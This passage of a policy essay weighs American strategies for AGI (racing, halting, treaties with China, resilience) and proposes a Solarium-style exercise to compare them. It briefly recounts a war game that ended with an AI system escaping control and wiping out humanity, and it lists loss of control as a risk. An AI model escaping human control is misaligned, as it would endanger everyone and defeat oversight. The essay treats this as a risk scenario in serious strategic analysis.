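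*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or possibly by bombing data centres. Each government would know this and hold back. Fortune (2025) reported the paper's conclusion that the United States should not pursue AGI through a Manhattan Project-style push.

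This is still a competitive strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to strengthen its own position in AI while keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The conditions for a credible threat of sabotage are also hard to meet, since each side has to notice when the other is getting close and be able to reach the project in time.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a stronger form of restraint, a halt to dangerous AI development, and compares it with a US national project that would try to build systems far smarter than human experts. The paper warns that such a project would alarm other countries and could fail in many ways, a lot of them catastrophic. It also finds that the two paths overlap more than one might expect. A national project would leave fewer developers to coordinate if the government later wanted to slow down, and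 the project itself could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. That switch seems hard to carry out, because by then the government would have spent heavily on winning.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, relies on an agreement with China. In *Introducing Plan A*, American officials come to see AI development as out of control, but their analysts warn that China would gain a dangerous lead if the United States slowed down alone. The president therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to prevent a reckless race, but they rely on each side's fear of sabotage.

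*AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, questions the analysts' warning. It argues for restraint on the ground that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States. On that view, a unilateral slowdown looks much less dangerous and a crash programme much harder to justify, but if the view is wrong, restraint could give China the lead that supporters of a race fear.

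*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), published by RAND in April, proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes. The country would also try to keep as many options open as possible for later leaders. The strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down, which is attractive if nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. Supporters of a race would reply that falling behind is itself a strategic disaster, and supporters of a halt would say that some disasters would leave later leaders with no options.

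Much of this disagreement is about facts. For instance, SCSP and Hendrycks disagree about whether China would let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and Plan A depends on China being willing to sign an agreement and keep it.

RAND's researchers have mostly looked for policies that people on different sides can accept. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can benefit from AI only in an environment where humans keep meaningful agency alongside AI systems, and that building it requires enough stability between rival powers. They hope to turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies.

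### How Washington sets AI strategy now

The executive branch has set the main direction of American AI policy without a public contest of this kind. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *The AI Action Plan* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes a 28-page document that relies little on Congress and has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure and international engagement. Janet Egan (2025) of the think tank CNAS saw the biggest change in the third pillar. The previous administration had concentrated on restricting the spread of American AI technology, whereas the new plan promotes it abroad.

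Mazarr and Agachi regard the plan as a wide-ranging set of short- and medium-term steps that still leaves the country without a comprehensive strategy. Even so, the administration has taken a position on the largest question. It declares on its website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in super intelligence" and will win. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order on 29 September that replaced the official term "artificial intelligence" with "SI".

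The decision to race has not settled how the government should treat AI companies. The Action Plan depends on American developers staying ahead, but the Pentagon blacklisted one of the leaders. Dean Ball, who helped write the plan, publicly condemned the blacklisting as an attempt to destroy a law-abiding American company. Baird points out that by the autumn of 2026 the heads of the major AI developers were asking for a slowdown and regulation, while Congress and the president were still far from agreeing on the government's role.

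Trump has assigned AI to a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) identified its leaders on 4 October as Jay Clayton, Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In 2025 Trump put Ferguson in charge of the Federal Trade Commission, Michael in charge of research and engineering at the Pentagon, and Kupor in charge of the federal government's personnel office.

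The Force has no statutory authority, so it depends on the president's support and on whatever powers its leaders hold in their other posts. Eisenhower's task forces also had no statutory authority, but they were advising a president who had asked to hear them disagree. The commission proposed in the Warner–Rounds bill would have its own power to subpoena witnesses and documents, but only for its study of the economy.

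## What an AI version would have to settle

The Warner–Rounds bill is the AI proposal with the clearest link to the Solarium name, but it has little in common with the 1953 exercise.

| | Project Solarium, 1953 | Cyberspace Solarium Commission | Warner–Rounds AI commission (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | President Eisenhower | Congress, by law | Two senators, in a bill |
| Who decided | Eisenhower | Commissioners agreed on recommendations; Congress and the president chose which to adopt | Members would vote on recommendations; Congress and the president would choose which to adopt |
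| Rival strategies assigned to teams | Yes, three | Yes, three | No |
| Secrecy | Secret, with files declassified in the mid-1980s | Public commission and report | Public bill, with a report to Congress |
| Time | Six weeks for the teams; just under six months from first meeting to signed policy | 19 months from law to report | 13 months for the final report |

In 1953 President Eisenhower asked for the contest between teams, heard their arguments, and could act on them. The cyber commission kept the competing teams, but nobody filled Eisenhower's role. The Warner–Rounds commission would have neither competing teams nor anyone in that role.

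19FortyFive's *Project Solarium 2.0* complains that "Solarium" has become a generic term for strategic brainstorming, and calls for making the original process a standard part of how presidents prepare a national security strategy. The event in CNAS's *National Security Strategy Solarium II Part 3* (2008) is an example of the looser use. The think tank commissioned five prominent thinkers to present their preferred American grand strategies at a one-day conference. A reviewer criticised each strategy, and the audience debated them. The speakers did not have to defend strategies they disliked, and nobody was there to choose among the five.

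### Solarium as a general method

Smith and colleagues, the British civil servants who want to revive the method, claim eight strengths for it, several of which concern clarity. A team that has to defend only one strategy must work out who would do what and when, and admit what the strategy would sacrifice. When all the teams present on the same day, listeners can also see where their assumptions differ.

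Assigning positions also encourages candour, because officials who argue for an unpopular policy are less likely to look disloyal if they were told to do it. This would be valuable in an administration committed to winning an AI race, where few officials would volunteer to make the case for a treaty with China. However, Smith and colleagues also want each team's leader to be a credible advocate who believes in the strategy, as Kennan did. These aims conflict because an assignment does little to protect someone already well known for holding the view. One compromise would be to appoint believers as chairmen and fill most of the other seats with people who have taken no public position on the strategy.

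They also praise the pace, "just over six weeks from inception to presidential decision". That figure is too low because it covers only the teams' own work. The same paper's timetable puts the presentations nearly ten weeks after the start, and the written policy came more than three months later. It may be more useful for a modern government to know that the exercise took little of Eisenhower's time, about a day at the start and a day at the end, with occasional check-ins between.

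Smith and colleagues leave the harder questions open. On authority, they cite James Andrew Lewis of CSIS, who credited part of the 1953 exercise's success to the president being its single, expert client. An AI exercise could also have a president as its only client, but it could not give that president anything like Eisenhower's experience of war and alliances. The president would therefore depend much more on advisers when judging the strategies, and those advisers might have favourites.

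An AI version would have to settle how much of the review to make public. Secrecy protected the 1953 teams from lobbying and let officials speak freely, but a public process brings in more ideas and gives the result more legitimacy. Both considerations matter for AI because AI companies lobby heavily and the public has a large stake. It would probably make sense to publish the question, the assigned strategies and the team members' names at the start, and to keep the intelligence and the teams' discussions secret.

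Access to information was easier in 1953, when the teams had presidential backing and the national security agencies held most of what they needed. Smith and colleagues point out that governments now have far more data but struggle to draw conclusions from it quickly, and that many of the important levers are outside government.

They also see a conflict between diversity and speed. The 1953 teams had about seven members each, and the organisers dropped many of the outsiders they had first wanted. An AI team would need people who understand the models, the chip industry, China, intelligence, economics and the law, which would nearly fill seven seats without anyone to represent the public. Witnesses can help fill the gaps. The 1953 plan let the teams question experts from across the government, who could be told only that they were assisting a War College project.

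Finally, Smith and colleagues ask whether a government could run several of these exercises at once. Eisenhower had one question, but AI raises many, from unemployment to autonomous weapons, so a contest over "AI strategy" in general would probably produce three teams talking about different things.

### An illustration: one question about AGI

In a hypothetical exercise, a president asks what the United States should do over the next three years about the development of AGI, at home and in China. The terms of reference set a single definition of AGI, assign three strategies, and require each task force to estimate what its strategy would cost if it worked and what would happen if it failed.

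| Task force | Assigned strategy | Costs to estimate | Failure to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A national programme to reach AGI first | Public money, electricity, chips, security controls on researchers | China sabotages the programme, or the developers lose control of a rushed system |
| B | An agreement with China to limit development | Inspections, delayed economic and medical benefits | China cheats and gains a lead |
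| C | Resilience, without trying to win the race or slow it | Stronger cyber and biological defences, counters to AI-enabled weapons | Another country reaches AGI first and keeps a lasting advantage |

The last column guards against a repeat of Task Force B's omission in 1953, when it left out the cost of a general war.

All three strategies have supporters who could help write the briefs. For Task Force A, Chessen and Martell's *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proposes the Apollo programme as a better model than the Manhattan Project because it drew on the whole of society. Task Force B could start from AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), which argues that the two countries share an interest in avoiding the race. Task Force C's strategy is Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout.

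Every team would get the same file of facts. It would cover what the best American models can do, including models that companies have not released, and the intelligence agencies' estimate of Chinese progress. It would also cover who makes and owns the advanced chips, how easily a spy could steal a model, and what has gone wrong so far. It would give a range of forecasts for when AGI will arrive, with the reasons behind each, because people would not agree on a single date.

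The timetable follows the 1953 staff plan fairly closely:

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Agencies, companies and outside forecasters brief all the teams together |
| 2 | Teams explore their strategies while a separate panel finishes the terms of reference |
| 3–4 | Teams draft plans and costs, then present them to the panel for criticism |
| 5 | Teams revise, and outside critics test every strategy against the same imagined crises |
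| 6 | Final rehearsal, then all three presentations to the president on one day |

The imagined crises come from the cyber commission. Six weeks is realistic only if someone has assembled the file beforehand, which could easily take longer than the contest. Before the teams start, the president should also name the staff who will write the final policy, because the 1953 teams refused to write it.

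Eisenhower's criteria adapt well. The risk of general war becomes the risk of catastrophe from a war with China, an attack using AI or the loss of control over an AI system. Allied support still matters, particularly from the countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. The review would again have to consider liberty as well as financial cost, because a secret national programme could put great power in a few hands, and an agreement might require intrusive monitoring of data centres. It also seems worth judging each strategy by how easily the country could change course if the strategy turned out to rest on a mistake, a criterion Eisenhower did not use. This criterion would favour Task Force C from the start, so the president should decide how much weight to give it before hearing the cases.

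### How war games differ

Governments and think tanks already run many AI exercises, but most test how events might unfold, whereas Solarium compares strategies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played rival powers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan, and the game ended with an AI system escaping control and wiping out humanity. The game's designers expect powerful AI soon and think it likely to be dangerous, and they built both beliefs into the rules, so the ending is not independent evidence for either. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, began a classified series of meetings at which officials played American and Chinese moves against each other.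 In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to a sudden crisis. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of simulations, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction. Such games can expose a decision that nobody has prepared for, but they are less suited to showing whether a national programme is better than a treaty, because the players are reacting to one crisis and nobody has to work out either policy in full. They combine easily with a Solarium-style comparison, as in the fifth week of the illustration.

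### Would the method transfer?

AI companies know things that the government does not. *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026) observes that these companies no longer give the public access to their best models because the models are so good at cyberattacks. A contest based on public information could therefore be out of date before it began. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the same problem in an exercise that RAND ran six times. Participants learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support. The players had to judge whether such claims were true, and they came away wanting the government to build its own ability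 to understand frontier AI.

Information is the easier problem to fix. Like the cyber commission, an AI exercise could have the power to subpoena witnesses, and it could combine confidential company briefings with the government's own tests. All the teams should hear the same briefings, because a company that hopes for subsidies has a reason to help Task Force A. Control over companies is harder to get, but Eisenhower did not control everything his strategy needed either, so each team had to predict how the allies would react. An AI team could similarly estimate which companies would cooperate, which would sue and which might move work abroad. Each team should tell the president in its presentation if its strategy only works when every developer cooperates voluntarily.

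A more awkward objection is that AI could change a great deal between the first briefing and the signed policy, and more again while agencies carry it out. The world changed during the 1953 exercise too. The Korean armistice came eleven days after the presentations, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August, but the comparison between strategies was still useful in October. A six-week exercise is also quick compared with the 13 months in the Warner–Rounds bill. The final policy could list events that would reopen the decision, such as proof that China had taken the lead. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly urges leaders to be ready to adapt their plans and notes that ideas that seem infeasible today may later look obvious.

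Uncertainty raises a deeper difficulty, because the Solarium method favours commitment. Smith and colleagues want each team to defend a "big bet" without hedging. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that confident AI policies rest on hidden assumptions about how the technology will develop, and that betting everything on one story is dangerous. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, another RAND paper similarly recommends that the United States follow a "Freedom of Action" strategy and spend money now to preserve its options. The money would pay for better knowledge of the most advanced systems at home and abroad, technology to verify possible agreements, and emergency plans.

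It is probably best to assign a team to argue for flexibility, rather than let it become the default compromise. That team would have to state what flexibility would sacrifice and which options it would allow to expire. Some surely would expire; for example, China might accept limits while the two countries are roughly level but refuse them once it is ahead.

An AI version would also have to settle a disagreement about facts. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts people who work on AI and national security into those who think AGI is imminent, those who expect AI to spread selectively through one sector after another, and those who compare it to the dot-com bubble. He thinks American strategy should align with one of these views. In the Two Moonshots exercise, participants' advice depended on beliefs of this kind. Those who thought the first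 country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even one that bypassed normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. How much time participants thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI.

This is a good reason to fix the definition in advance, but it does not rule out a contest. Eisenhower's teams never agreed on whether time favoured the Soviet Union. The president needs each team to say which disputed claims its strategy depends on, and how badly the strategy would do if they were false. Opponents can do some of this together. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and researchers who expect gradual change set out where they agree. The exercise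 also doesn't require everyone to think AGI is likely. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd treat it only as a technically credible possibility, arguing that ignoring it would leave the country without ideas if it arrived.

RAND's work on polarised AGI debates also offers some shared ground on aims. Predd and colleagues think that even the United States and China have a common interest in avoiding futures in which they can no longer determine their own course. All three task forces could accept that, but it is too general to help a president decide how much risk to run for a six-month lead.

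The people who write the options have a great deal of power, and no safeguard can fully remove it. The 1953 planners left out the options at both extremes. The illustration has the same weakness, because no team argues for a complete halt to AGI development or for leaving the companies largely alone. Either could be the best policy. A separate panel could publish the draft options and invite people to propose missing ones, using RAND's six archetypal strategies as a checklist. The terms of reference could also let a team report that its assigned strategy was bad, as Kennan said his team could. The panel would still have to exclude some options, because a single day of presentations can fit only so many teams.

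Advocacy might also harden existing factions. The 1953 teams' refusal to write a joint paper is some evidence for this. Smith and colleagues take the opposite view, that letting rivals argue in front of the president helps them accept the decision. Both could be true, since people can lose an argument, stay unconvinced and still carry out the policy. Assigned roles should do less damage than an event like the 2008 conference, where the speakers defended their own opinions in public. Putting some known supporters of a race on Task Force B and some supporters of a treaty on Task Force A would help. They might argue slightly less passionately, but they would be better prepared for the other side's objections.

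The strongest current objection is that a president who has already chosen a strategy has no use for the exercise. The Trump administration has committed to winning the AI race. In August 2025, TIME reported that the administration considered losing the lead to China a bigger danger than losing control of AI. Dean Ball, who had just left the White House, said most officials there thought a runaway "intelligence explosion" was unlikely.

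Eisenhower may have largely made up his mind too, and the exercise still helped him bring his officials along. A president set on winning the AI race could hold a narrower contest over how to win, for example between a national programme and private companies with lighter regulation. One team might adopt Sullivan's position that safety is part of winning, because the point of the race is to end up with AI that works for people. But that contest would leave out Task Force B's strategy. Alternatively, outsiders could prepare all the cases for the next president, who takes office in January 2029. Eisenhower began his review less than four months into his first term, when he had little record of his own to defend. According to TIME, Sam Altman of OpenAI expects the first AGI before Trump leaves office. If he is right, those cases would come too late to influence how the country reaches AGI.
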